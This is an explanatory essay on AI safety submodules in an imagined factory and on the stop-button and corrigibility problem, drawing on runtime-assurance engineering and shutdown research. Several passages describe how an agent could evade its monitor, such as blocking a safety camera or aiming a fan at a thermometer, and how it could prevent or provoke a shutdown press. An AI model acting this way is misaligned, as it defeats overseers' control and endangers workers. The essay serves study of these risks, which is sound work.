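# Safety submodules that overrule a factory AI, and the stop-button problem

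## A factory run by an AI and a module that can overrule it

A safety submodule checks an AI system's commands and can replace them with safe ones when it detects danger, so that the system can make mistakes without hurting anybody. AI safety researchers worry that a system pursuing a goal may have a reason to stop anything else from taking control, because it usually achieves less of its goal while something else controls it. Much of the work on this worry deals with off switches that people press. An automatic override in a factory only partly resembles such a switch, so the worry may or may not apply to it.

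### The factory

Suppose a manufacturer has an AI run a plant. The AI sets the line speeds, oven temperatures and robot arm movements to maximize output. This AI is the *primary agent*.

The primary agent's commands first go to the *safety submodule*, which combines them with the sensor readings and predicts what will happen if the machines carry them out. If the prediction stays within fixed limits, such as how hot an oven may get or how close a moving arm may come to a person, the command goes through to the machines. If it crosses a limit, the machines receive a different command. This event is called an *override*, and while it lasts, a *backup controller* runs the plant. Engineers trust this program because it only slows the belt, lets the oven cool and holds the arms still. The primary agent then resumes control.

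Cutting the power would be simpler, but a sudden stop can leave a plant unsafe. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law regulates stopping, contrasts an escalator, which anyone can halt with a red button, with a process plant, which has to shut down in sequence. It notes that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or something similar, and that the system then come to a halt "in a safe state". For an oven full of half-cured parts, the safe state may be a slow cool-down, which somebody has to program beforehand.

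The submodule can also be wrong. It may miss a real danger, or it may override a safe action. The second error, a *false alarm*, reduces output without protecting anyone.

### How close real plants come to this

AI systems already do limited factory work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns images and language into robot movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets, sorted them and placed them in containers, with a 96% success rate. One model handled the sequence of the work while another moved the arms and hands. The project is a proof of concept, and sorting brackets is a much narrower task than running the plant.

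A learning system with an even smaller job has run one purification tower at a Japanese chemical plant in routine production for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the system's co-developer Yokogawa. The AI controls two valves that operators used to adjust about every 15 minutes, holding the level in the tower steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The company reports about 40% less steam use than under manual control. Rule-based limits constrain the controller, the plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block or stop equipment when conditions become unsafe) remain active, and operators can switch the AI off. The arrangement is a small version of the imagined factory, except that this AI can only adjust two valves and cannot disconnect an interlock by doing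 so.

Engineers have begun to put language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, in a similar position. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent that changes settings on commercial air-handling equipment of the kind used in industrial dry rooms. Every command it issues passes through a fixed layer of checks, including one for whether a person has recently given the plant an instruction. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that does more of the operator's job. It proposes how to recover a process plant from a fault, and an external validator checks each proposal before the equipment acts on it.

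The primary agent in the imagined factory is more general than most industrial controllers. It runs the whole plant, can plan far ahead, and has some knowledge of the submodule.

### Objectives, policies and learning

The *objective* is the quantity by which the primary agent ranks outcomes. In the factory, it might be the number of defect-free units shipped. The agent cannot know which outcome a setting will produce, so it ranks its options by *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A fast line that sometimes jams can have a higher expected output than a slow line that never jams.

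A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. For example, part of a policy might be to slow the belt when the oven runs hot and the belt is full. In the usual notation, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ when the plant is in state $s$.

Nobody could write out a policy for a whole factory by hand. *Reinforcement learning* is a way of finding one by trial and error. The designers define a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy in favour of actions that led to more of it. Much of the trial and error can take place in simulation, and the tower controller in Japan learned on a simulator that the engineers had built from plant data. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give the standard statement of the aim, which is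 to find the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. An agent can learn such a policy. If it has a good enough model of the factory, it could instead calculate which course of action has the highest expected value and take it.

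The formula assumes that the machines carry out the action the policy selects. Langlois and Everitt study what happens when a supervisor, a constraint or a damaged motor changes that action before it is carried out. The reward then depends on what the plant actually did.

### The puzzle

The submodule exists to stop a misbehaving agent from doing damage. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tests a language model as supervisor of a simulated distillation process. It explicitly bases its case for safety on a fixed gate outside the learned component, not on any property of the learned policy. This is a sensible way to build a plant when nobody can fully vouch for the agent, but it works only as long as the gate keeps working.

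During an override, the belt slows and the ovens cool, so fewer units leave the dock. If two possible years differ only in their number of overrides, the year with fewer has the higher output, and an agent that ranks years by output ranks it higher. Unless the designers have put something else into the objective, the injuries that the overrides would have prevented affect the ranking only to the extent that they hold up production.

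A small example with numbers comes from Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the carrying matters more. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, which earns it nothing. An attempt outdoors therefore has an expected reward of

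$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 0.5,$$

and that is before counting the unrewarded step of going out. Sorting boxes pays better. The designers set the rewards correctly for the job they had in mind, and the interruptions turned it into a different job, one in which the robot does best to stay indoors.

A learning agent can learn to evade the submodule without planning to. Suppose that in one training run a robot arm happens to leave a crate in front of a camera that the submodule depends on. The submodule misses a breach, so the line keeps running and the reward is higher than usual. An algorithm that credits the reward to whatever came before it will make the arm a little more likely to leave a crate there again. After enough runs the arm may block the camera reliably, although nothing in the agent represents a submodule or the idea of evading one.

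In the best-known form of the puzzle, people can press a button to switch an agent off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue that an agent with almost any objective has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can achieve more of the objective by continuing to run. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. The *stop-button problem* is how to design a useful agent that stops when told to and doesn't try to prevent or cause the order.

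The factory's submodule does not wait for anyone to press a button. Under Orseau and Armstrong's definition, an interruption may begin either when an operator sends a signal from a remote control or when the system automatically recognises that a robot is at the edge of a cliff. But an off switch may end the agent's work for good, whereas the backup controller returns control of the plant to the agent once the readings settle. A person at a button can also change their mind for reasons the agent cannot foresee, while a submodule with fixed limits always reacts to the same readings in the same way.

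### Compliance and tampering

That regularity gives the agent an innocent way to avoid overrides. If the oven is nearing its limit, the agent can turn the heat down before the submodule has to step in. Avoiding overrides by staying within the safety limits is called *compliance*, and it is what the engineers hoped the limits would produce. The agent could also direct a stream of cool air onto the temperature sensor. The oven would run as hot as before, but the reading would stay normal and the submodule would let every command through. This is *tampering*, which means making overrides less likely by any means other than behaving safely. Talking a technician into disconnecting the submodule would also be tampering, and so would blocking the camera with the crate, even if the agent put it there through blind trial and error.

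Both strategies reduce the number of overrides, so a plant manager cannot tell from the override log alone which one the agent has adopted. If a month passes without an override, the agent may have kept the ovens cool, or it may have cooled only the sensor.

Langlois and Everitt make a related but somewhat different distinction. One kind of agent steers its surroundings towards states where overrides constrain it less, for instance by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. The other kind deals with the override in the present step. It may simply choose a permitted action, which is compliance, but its inner workings may also come to give an overseer who inspects them a false sense of understanding, which is tampering. Steering the surroundings can also be good or bad, since an agent that keeps the whole plant well away from its limits is doing that too. People on the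 factory floor need to know whether the danger fell along with the number of overrides.

Compliance also has drawbacks. The warehouse robot that stays out of the rain doesn't disable anything or deceive anyone, but it also doesn't move the boxes outside. A factory agent could likewise stop making the product that brings its ovens closest to the limit, even when customers are waiting for that product. Compliance also does little against false alarms, because an agent that already behaves safely can avoid them only by staying further from the limit, which reduces output further.

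### Reason, disposition and ability

"Would the agent resist?" runs together three questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

One question is whether the agent has a *reason* to resist. It has one if some act of tampering has a higher expected value, by the agent's own objective, than every course that leaves the submodule alone, including compliance. This doesn't imply resentment or fear of being switched off. The answer can be calculated from the objective, the options and the probabilities. It can go either way, because tampering takes time and effort, it may fail, and engineers who discover it may shut down the line.

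An agent that has a reason to tamper with the module may still not act on it. Having a reason here means only that tampering would earn a higher score, and the process that produces the agent's behaviour may not respond to that. The agent may never discover that tampering is profitable, or its training may have given it a firm habit of leaving safety equipment alone. The learning algorithm also matters, so two agents with the same factory and the same rewards could differ in whether they learn to block the camera. Langlois and Everitt show that some common algorithms learn policies that ignore overrides altogether, while others learn, to varying degrees, to avoid overrides that reduce reward.

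Whether the agent could succeed depends as much on the plant as on the agent: which machines it commands, which files it can write to, and whom it can talk to. Soares and colleagues observe that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. The problem arises when an agent is general enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or manipulating the people who would press it. Perez similarly distinguishes escalators from capable AI agents, which can act strategically against an interruption.

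People who work on the problem disagree about which of these to rely on. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an agent more intelligent than its makers might find a way past limits that looked solid to them. They would rather remove the agent's reason to resist. Plant engineers tend to build protections that do not depend on what the agent is trying to do. Control Global quotes the manager Yoshiro Sakura as saying that at the Japanese chemical plant, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

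## How engineers build a safety override

Engineers who want a protection that works regardless of the main controller's goals often start from the *Simplex architecture*, a 1990s design that pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, trusted one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), the design was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and update control software while the equipment kept running. If the new controller misbehaved, the simple one took over. The same design can be used when the unproven controller is an AI.

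### The parts and the cycle they run through

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes five parts. The *plant* is the equipment under control, here the ovens, belts and arms. The *primary controller*, which in the factory is the primary agent, runs the plant most of the time and needs no safety proof. The *monitor* reads the state of the plant and the commands on their way to it. The *backup controller* continuously computes a safe response, so one is always ready. The *decision logic* selects which controller's command reaches the machines. The monitor and the decision logic make up the factory's safety submodule.

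These parts repeat the same cycle many times a second. For each command, the monitor calculates what state the plant would be in one step later. The decision logic sends the command to the machines only if that state is within the limits and the backup controller could keep the plant within them from then on. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

The safety argument is by induction. Suppose the backup can handle the plant's current state. The submodule passes a command only if the backup can also handle the state that follows. If the submodule blocks the command, the backup takes over and keeps the plant in states it can handle. Either way, the backup can handle the next state and, by the same reasoning, every state after it. The argument doesn't depend on how the primary agent chooses its commands, so it holds whether that agent is a neural network or a human operator.

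This saves a great deal of work because engineers have to verify only the monitor, the decision logic and the backup, which are small programs with narrow jobs, and they don't have to verify them again when somebody retrains the AI. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that the design adds components that can fail and gives an attacker more to attack, and they advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

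The decision logic also needs a rule for returning control. An *unlatched* design returns it as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make the plant switch rapidly between two controllers and wear out its motors and valves. A *latched* design waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed delay or an operator's approval. A *reversionary* backup controller keeps control and finishes the job itself, usually less efficiently. Designs that look almost identical in a description can have very different effects on an agent that maximizes output, since one may slow the plant for ten seconds while another takes control away from the agent for the rest of the shift.

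### Why the switch has to come early

A submodule often has to act before the plant crosses a limit, because moving machines take time to stop and hot ovens take time to cool. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Take a carriage that slides along a rail towards a barrier at distance $d$. If it moves at speed $v$ and its brakes can slow it at a rate of at most $b$, it can stop in time only if

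$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

A carriage moving at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs one metre to stop. If it is 0.8 metres from an obstacle at that speed, a crash is certain even though the carriage hasn't touched anything yet. The submodule therefore has to apply the brakes while at least one metre remains.

The same idea applies to any plant. Let $\mathcal{C}_A$ be the set of states that break no limit, and let $\phi^{u_b}(t;x)$ be the state the plant reaches if it starts in state $x$ and the backup controller $u_b$ runs it for a time $t$. The states from which the backup can still keep the plant safe are

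$$\mathcal{C}_S = \{\,x : \phi^{u_b}(t;x) \in \mathcal{C}_A \text{ for all } t \ge 0\,\}.$$

The submodule has to switch to the backup before the plant leaves $\mathcal{C}_S$, which may be long before it leaves $\mathcal{C}_A$. A weaker backup makes $\mathcal{C}_S$ smaller. With brakes half as strong, the submodule would have to start braking twice as far from the barrier, leaving the agent less of the rail to use.

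Engineers can sometimes calculate $\mathcal{C}_S$ in advance, but this may be impossible in practice for a plant with many interacting variables. The alternative is to simulate the backup's response at every step until it reaches a state the engineers know to be safe, such as a stopped belt. These forecasts become less reliable the longer the recovery takes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) arrives at the same requirement by treating control as a game between the system and its environment. The environment may make any move the model allows. The system wins if it never enters a state from which the environment could force it to break a rule. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before any sensor could detect that it was falling.

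### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a well-documented working example that overrides a human pilot. It entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in late 2014. It combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map, and repeatedly forecasts the path an escape manoeuvre would take. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It forecasts the escape path, not just the pilot's current path, because it has to take over while escape is still possible.

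In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in its first years of service, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The latter also states that three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from pilots flying aircraft into the ground under control, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is now adopting the system for its Super Hornets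 and Growlers.

The hard part was keeping the system from intervening too soon. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have acted before then, so an activation with less time remaining does not count as a nuisance. Activating later interferes less but leaves less room for errors in the map or the forecast.

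Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. This ranking proved critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot said in a study that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The requirements included an off switch for pilots, and having it made them trust the system more.

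The pilots had a reason to disable their safety submodule and were able to do so. The developers addressed this mainly by making false alarms very rare. The factory's designers can do the same, but they would be unlikely to let the primary agent turn the submodule off.

### Masking, replacement and correction

Auto GCAS replaces the pilot's command with its own. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this *action replacement*. The other approaches in the survey are *action masking*, which removes unsafe options before the agent chooses, and *action projection*, which changes an unsafe command to the nearest safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues use *shield* both for a device that gives the agent a list of safe actions beforehand and for one that corrects its choice afterwards.

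Replacement has a simple formula. Let $\varphi(s,a)$ equal 1 if the submodule has verified that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\psi(s)$ be the backup controller's action in that state. The machines then carry out

$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1,\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The submodule treats any action it cannot verify as unsafe, so it can raise false alarms about harmless actions. As long as its model of the plant is right, it never lets a dangerous action through.

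Suppose an oven is at 236 °C and must not exceed 250 °C. The agent chooses a heater setting from 0 to 100% for the next minute. In the submodule's model, a setting of $p$ per cent raises the temperature by $p/10$ degrees during that minute. Heat stored in the elements then raises it by another $p/10$ degrees, even with the heater off. The oven will therefore peak at $236 + p/5$ degrees, and the highest safe setting is 70%. The agent would choose 90%, with a belt speed to match. The oven would be within the limit after a minute, at 245 °C, but would then climb to 254 °C even if the heater were switched off.

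With masking, the agent cannot issue that command. It can only choose heater settings up to 70%, so it can pick the best of those and a belt speed to match. The override log stays empty even though the submodule has limited the agent's choices.

With replacement, the agent commands 90%, but the heater receives the backup's setting of zero. The oven cools, the belt slows, and a batch may come out under-cured.

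With correction, the submodule solves a small optimization problem:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}} \; \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat{a}) = 1.$$

Here the distance is the difference between two heater settings, and the answer is 70%. The oven loses little heat, but the belt is still running at the speed the agent chose for a hotter oven, so the parts may come out under-cured unless the correction also covers the belt.

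The methods also have different requirements. Masking requires the submodule to work out all the safe actions before every choice. Correction requires a meaningful distance between actions, and there may be none between opening a valve and starting a pump. Replacement with a fixed backup requires the submodule to check only the command the agent has issued. Krasowski and colleagues note that when the full set of safe actions takes too long to compute, a fixed backup is the only feasible kind of replacement.

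In the researchers' tests, which involved balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor drone, all three methods kept the system safe. Replacement, the simplest method, gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Training improved further when they deducted some reward each time the safety check stepped in, although such a penalty also increases the incentive to avoid overrides by any available means.

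### What industrial practice adds

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on, so that a robot arm can keep holding its load. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. ISO 13850, which Perez also cites, requires that a single human action start an emergency stop and that the stop override all other functions.

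The override in the imagined factory is closest to category 2, because the arms hold still under power until the agent resumes. It therefore cannot serve as the emergency stop. The plant also needs a red button that works even if the submodule fails.

Pressing the emergency stop in a refinery or chemical reactor can be dangerous, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore design the shutdown sequence in advance and use several layers of protection in case one fails. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If that fails, a *safety instrumented system*, with sensors, logic and shutdown valves, brings the process to a safe state once a measurement crosses a threshold.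 Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if that system fails.

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard for these safety systems, calls for enough separation from ordinary production control that a failure in the production controls does not compromise the safety function. In the factory, the submodule should therefore run on a different computer from the primary agent and should not rely on a temperature reading that the agent's software has already processed.

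Engineers must also choose what happens when the safety system itself fails. Process plants are commonly designed to move towards a safe state when power or a signal is lost. Auto GCAS instead stops intervening when a subsystem it depends on fails, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground, and a pilot is normally there to fly. The choice affects what an agent could gain by tampering. Breaking a sensor would free the agent from overrides if the failure disables the submodule, but would stop the agent's output if the failure shuts down the line.

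The law specifies less of this than the standards do. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop that leads to a safe state, but Perez finds that the Act does not specify what counts as safe, who may order the stop, or how to deal with a system that evades it. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey contain binding requirements about stopping.

### Recent versions for AI controllers

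Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system around neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. The networks run under Linux in one part of a computer. The monitor, the backup controller, and the code that handles sensing and motor commands run in another, and a small supervising program called a hypervisor keeps the two parts separate. The monitor can switch to the backup when the controlled machine nears an unsafe state or when the neural network answers too late.

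The researchers tested the design on a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the pendulum, they could calculate a region from which the backup controller was certain to restore balance. The rover's surroundings were too varied for such a calculation, so its monitor enforced limits on speed and on distance from obstacles. The fallback prevented faults due to the learned controller in both cases, but only the pendulum's monitor rested on a mathematical guarantee of recovery, and a busy factory floor is more like the rover's surroundings.

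Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, proposes a supervisor for Amazon's warehouse robots. The baseline design can only carry on or make an emergency stop, and the supervisor adds intermediate responses, such as slowing down. A robot may travel at no more than 1 metre per second within two metres of a person, and 0.5 metres per second within one metre. When the robot detects a person inside its braking distance, the stop command must follow within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases. At least 95% of interventions must succeed, and fewer than 2% may create a new hazard. These were targets, and as of March 2026 Amazon had not yet scheduled a pilot with ten robots.

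Negri's hazard analysis includes accidents in which every component works as designed. In one scenario, a site runs 50 robots on a system meant for 20, and the delay in processing sensor data rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2 metres per second, a robot travels about 4 centimetres during the shorter delay and 36 during the longer one. A monitor designed for the shorter delay would start braking too late.

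Engineers are considering the same structure for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) places such models under a Simplex layer with a verified safe controller. It proposes that each learned component come with a written list of the conditions it depends on, including sensor quality, delays and the surroundings it was built for, and report when those conditions no longer hold.

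### What a safety guarantee assumes

This kind of guarantee is conditional. If the plant starts in a state the backup can handle, and certain assumptions about the model, the sensors and the backup are true, then no sequence of commands from the primary agent can push the plant past its limits.

The model has to be *conformant*, Krasowski and colleagues' term for a model that allows for everything relevant to safety that the real plant might do. It can be much simpler than the plant as long as any errors are on the side of caution. Engineers usually represent what they don't know as a disturbance of limited size, and require the plant to stay safe for every disturbance up to that size. For example, if the heat stored in the oven's elements might add as much as $p/8$ degrees instead of $p/10$, the highest safe setting falls from 70% to about 62%.

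The submodule also needs measurements of the plant's state with a known margin of error. If the thermometer may read up to 2 degrees low, then when it shows 236 °C the oven might be at 238 °C. Allowing for both this error and the uncertainty about stored heat lowers the highest safe setting to 53%. Each allowance extends the guarantee to more possible conditions but somewhat reduces the agent's output.

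The backup must perform as calculated. The heater has to switch off on command, the brakes have to be as strong as modelled, and the signal has to arrive in time. The backup's action must also be safe in ways that the main limit doesn't cover. For example, Auto GCAS must not activate during aerial refuelling. In the factory, an arm that freezes halfway through lifting a tray out of the oven may create a new problem.

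Finally, the guarantee covers only the limits written into the specification. A limit on temperature does not limit fumes. Designers may also deliberately weaken the specification. In autonomous driving, for instance, they commonly exclude unavoidable collisions caused by other road users.

Under these conditions, the guarantee holds even if the primary agent's commands are as harmful as possible. But it covers only what the agent does to the plant through commands that the submodule has checked correctly, so it doesn't settle whether the agent could resist being overruled. The usual error bounds account for noise, wear and imperfect models. They allow for a primary agent that makes mistakes, but seldom for one that plans around the submodule.

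People have already deliberately attacked safety systems. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Nesti and colleagues use their hypervisor partly to stop an intruder on the neural network's side from reaching the safety software.

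The agent can cool the temperature sensor without any access to the submodule's software. Suppose the agent controls a ventilation fan and turns it so that the thermometer reads 15 °C too low. The fan command breaks no limit, so the submodule passes it. The oven is at 251 °C, but the thermometer reads 236 °C, so the submodule allows a heater setting of 70%. The oven then peaks at 265 °C. The submodule checked every command and calculated correctly. Separating its software from the agent's would not have helped, because the agent needs the fan to run the factory.

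## The stop-button problem

An agent has a reason to aim a fan at the thermometer only if it gains from being overridden less often. The best-known analysis of this incentive, by Soares and colleagues, covers the simpler case of a stop button. They chose the button as a small model of correction in general and did not expect anyone to build their version into a real machine.

### What a solution has to achieve

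Soares and colleagues require four things of a corrigible agent. It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems. A corrigible factory agent would tell the engineers if a crate was blocking the safety camera, and any program it wrote to run the conveyor belts would also stop on command.

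For the button alone, they set five requirements for the agent's objective:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down once somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
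5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal objective.

An agent that never did anything would meet the four safety requirements. The problem is hard because the agent also has to be useful.

In 2015, no known design met all five. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes one that meets four, with an extension to cover agents that the first agent builds. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Nayebi with a framework that puts several objectives in a strict order of priority and provably satisfies criteria for corrigibility.

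A safe shutdown is as hard to define for a general agent as for a process plant. An agent halfway through constructing a building, for example, might have to keep running for days to take it down. Soares and colleagues assume in their model that the programmers have already solved this problem.

### Act, button, act

The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent sees what they did and acts again. The first action can affect how likely the programmers are to press the button. For example, the agent might send them a reassuring report or lock the door to the room where the button is.

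The agent's objective has two parts. If nobody presses the button, the agent ranks outcomes by its normal objective, such as output. If somebody presses it, shutting down is worth a fixed amount $c$ to the agent and anything else is worth less. The agent therefore always shuts down after a press, but it may have a reason to influence whether anyone presses the button.

Let $v(a)$ be the value of first action $a$ if nobody presses the button, and $p(a)$ the probability of a press after that action. The expected value of the action is

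$$E(a) = \bigl(1 - p(a)\bigr)\,v(a) + p(a)\,c.$$

Soares and colleagues prove two theorems about this agent. Both concern an available action that scores lower than the agent's normal action on the normal objective but changes the probability of a press. If the action makes a press less likely, the agent prefers it to the normal action when $c$ is low enough. If it makes a press more likely, the agent prefers it when $c$ is high enough.

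Take a factory agent with three options:

| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | $5 + 0.5c$ |
| Prevent the press | 9 | 10% | $8.1 + 0.1c$ |
| Provoke the press | 9 | 90% | $0.9 + 0.9c$ |

If shutdown is worth 5, normal work has an expected value of 7.5 and prevention 8.6, so the agent prevents the button press. If shutdown is worth 12, normal work has an expected value of 11 and provocation 11.7, so the agent provokes the button press. If shutdown is worth 9, the agent works normally, because normal work has an expected value of 9.5 and the other two options each have 9.

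To find where the agent switches, set the expected values equal. Prevention beats normal work when $8.1 + 0.1c > 5 + 0.5c$, which means $c < 7.75$. Provocation beats it when $0.9 + 0.9c > 5 + 0.5c$, which means $c > 10.25$. The proof of the first theorem gives the lower threshold in general form:

$$c < v(\text{prevent}) - \frac{\bigl(1 - p(\text{normal})\bigr)\,\chi}{\delta}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the AI's loss from prevention, which is 1 in the example, and $\delta$ is the resulting reduction in the chance of a press, which is 0.4. The formula gives $9 - 0.5/0.4 = 7.75$. The AI has less incentive to use prevention that is less effective. If prevention reduced the chance of a press only from 50% to 40%, the threshold would drop to 4.

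Provocation can be dangerous even though the agent ends up switched off. The button exists to stop bad behaviour, so an agent that can't reach it could get someone to press it by behaving badly. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately do harm. In the factory, it might swing an arm close to a worker's head.

An action that makes a press less likely can also be benign. An agent might spend extra effort making sure that a program it has written obeys shutdown commands, which might reassure the programmers. This also lowers output and reduces the chance of a press. The theorem therefore covers compliance as well as tampering, and the agent will choose whichever has the higher expected value.

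### Why the safe range disappears

The agent leaves the button alone between 7.75 and 10.25, but this range exists only because manipulation lowers the agent's utility. If preventing or provoking the press lowers it by $\chi$ and the probabilities stay the same, the safe range runs from $10 - 2.25\chi$ to $10 + 0.25\chi$. When $\chi$ is 0.1, the range is 9.775 to 10.025. When $\chi$ is 0, the only safe value is exactly 10. A more capable agent will probably find ways to influence the people at the button while losing less utility, so the designers' margin for error shrinks as the agent improves.

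The right value of $c$ also changes over time. Suppose the designers set $c$ at 10. A large order then arrives, raising the value of normal work to 14 and that of the other two actions to 13. Prevention now has an expected value of 12.7 and normal work 12, so the agent prevents the press. If instead a supplier fails and the values drop to 6 and 5, provocation has an expected value of 9.5 and normal work 8. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that wins the lottery. They then examine indifference, in which a correction term keeps adjusting the value of shutdown to match the agent's prospects.

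Forbidding or penalizing manipulation, another obvious remedy, can go wrong, as Hudson shows in a small grid world. An agent has to reach a target tile and crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designers forbid or penalize refusal, the agent does best by making a detour to disable the requests first. If they reward acceptance, it does best by looping back to trigger requests that would not otherwise have come.

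In a world this small, the designers could penalize the detour as well, but a factory AI could prevent a request in more ways than anyone could list. Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty for deception only leads the agent to look for ways to mislead its programmers that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

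### Thornley's theorems

The 2015 results apply to an agent that maximizes a numerical expected value. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves results for a wider class of agents, as long as they know about the button and can interfere with it.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These choices change only the probability of a press. They use up no time or materials, so manipulation is free. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

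- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do or get next after each choice.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button, although it may care whether somebody presses it.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind exchanging some chance of one for an equal chance of the other.
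- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the better one.

Suppose such an agent would rather keep running than shut down. It foresees that all three choices lead to the same two results with different probabilities. It doesn't mind having tried to manipulate the button, so only the probabilities matter. Trying to prevent the press gives it the best chance of continuing, so it will reliably try to prevent it. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers shutting down will reliably try to cause a press.

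The word "reliably" depends on a further assumption, that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another. The theorem therefore assumes that an agent with a reason to manipulate the button will try to, but a trained system may not. It also doesn't show that the agent would succeed, because the probabilities are the agent's own estimates and could be wrong.

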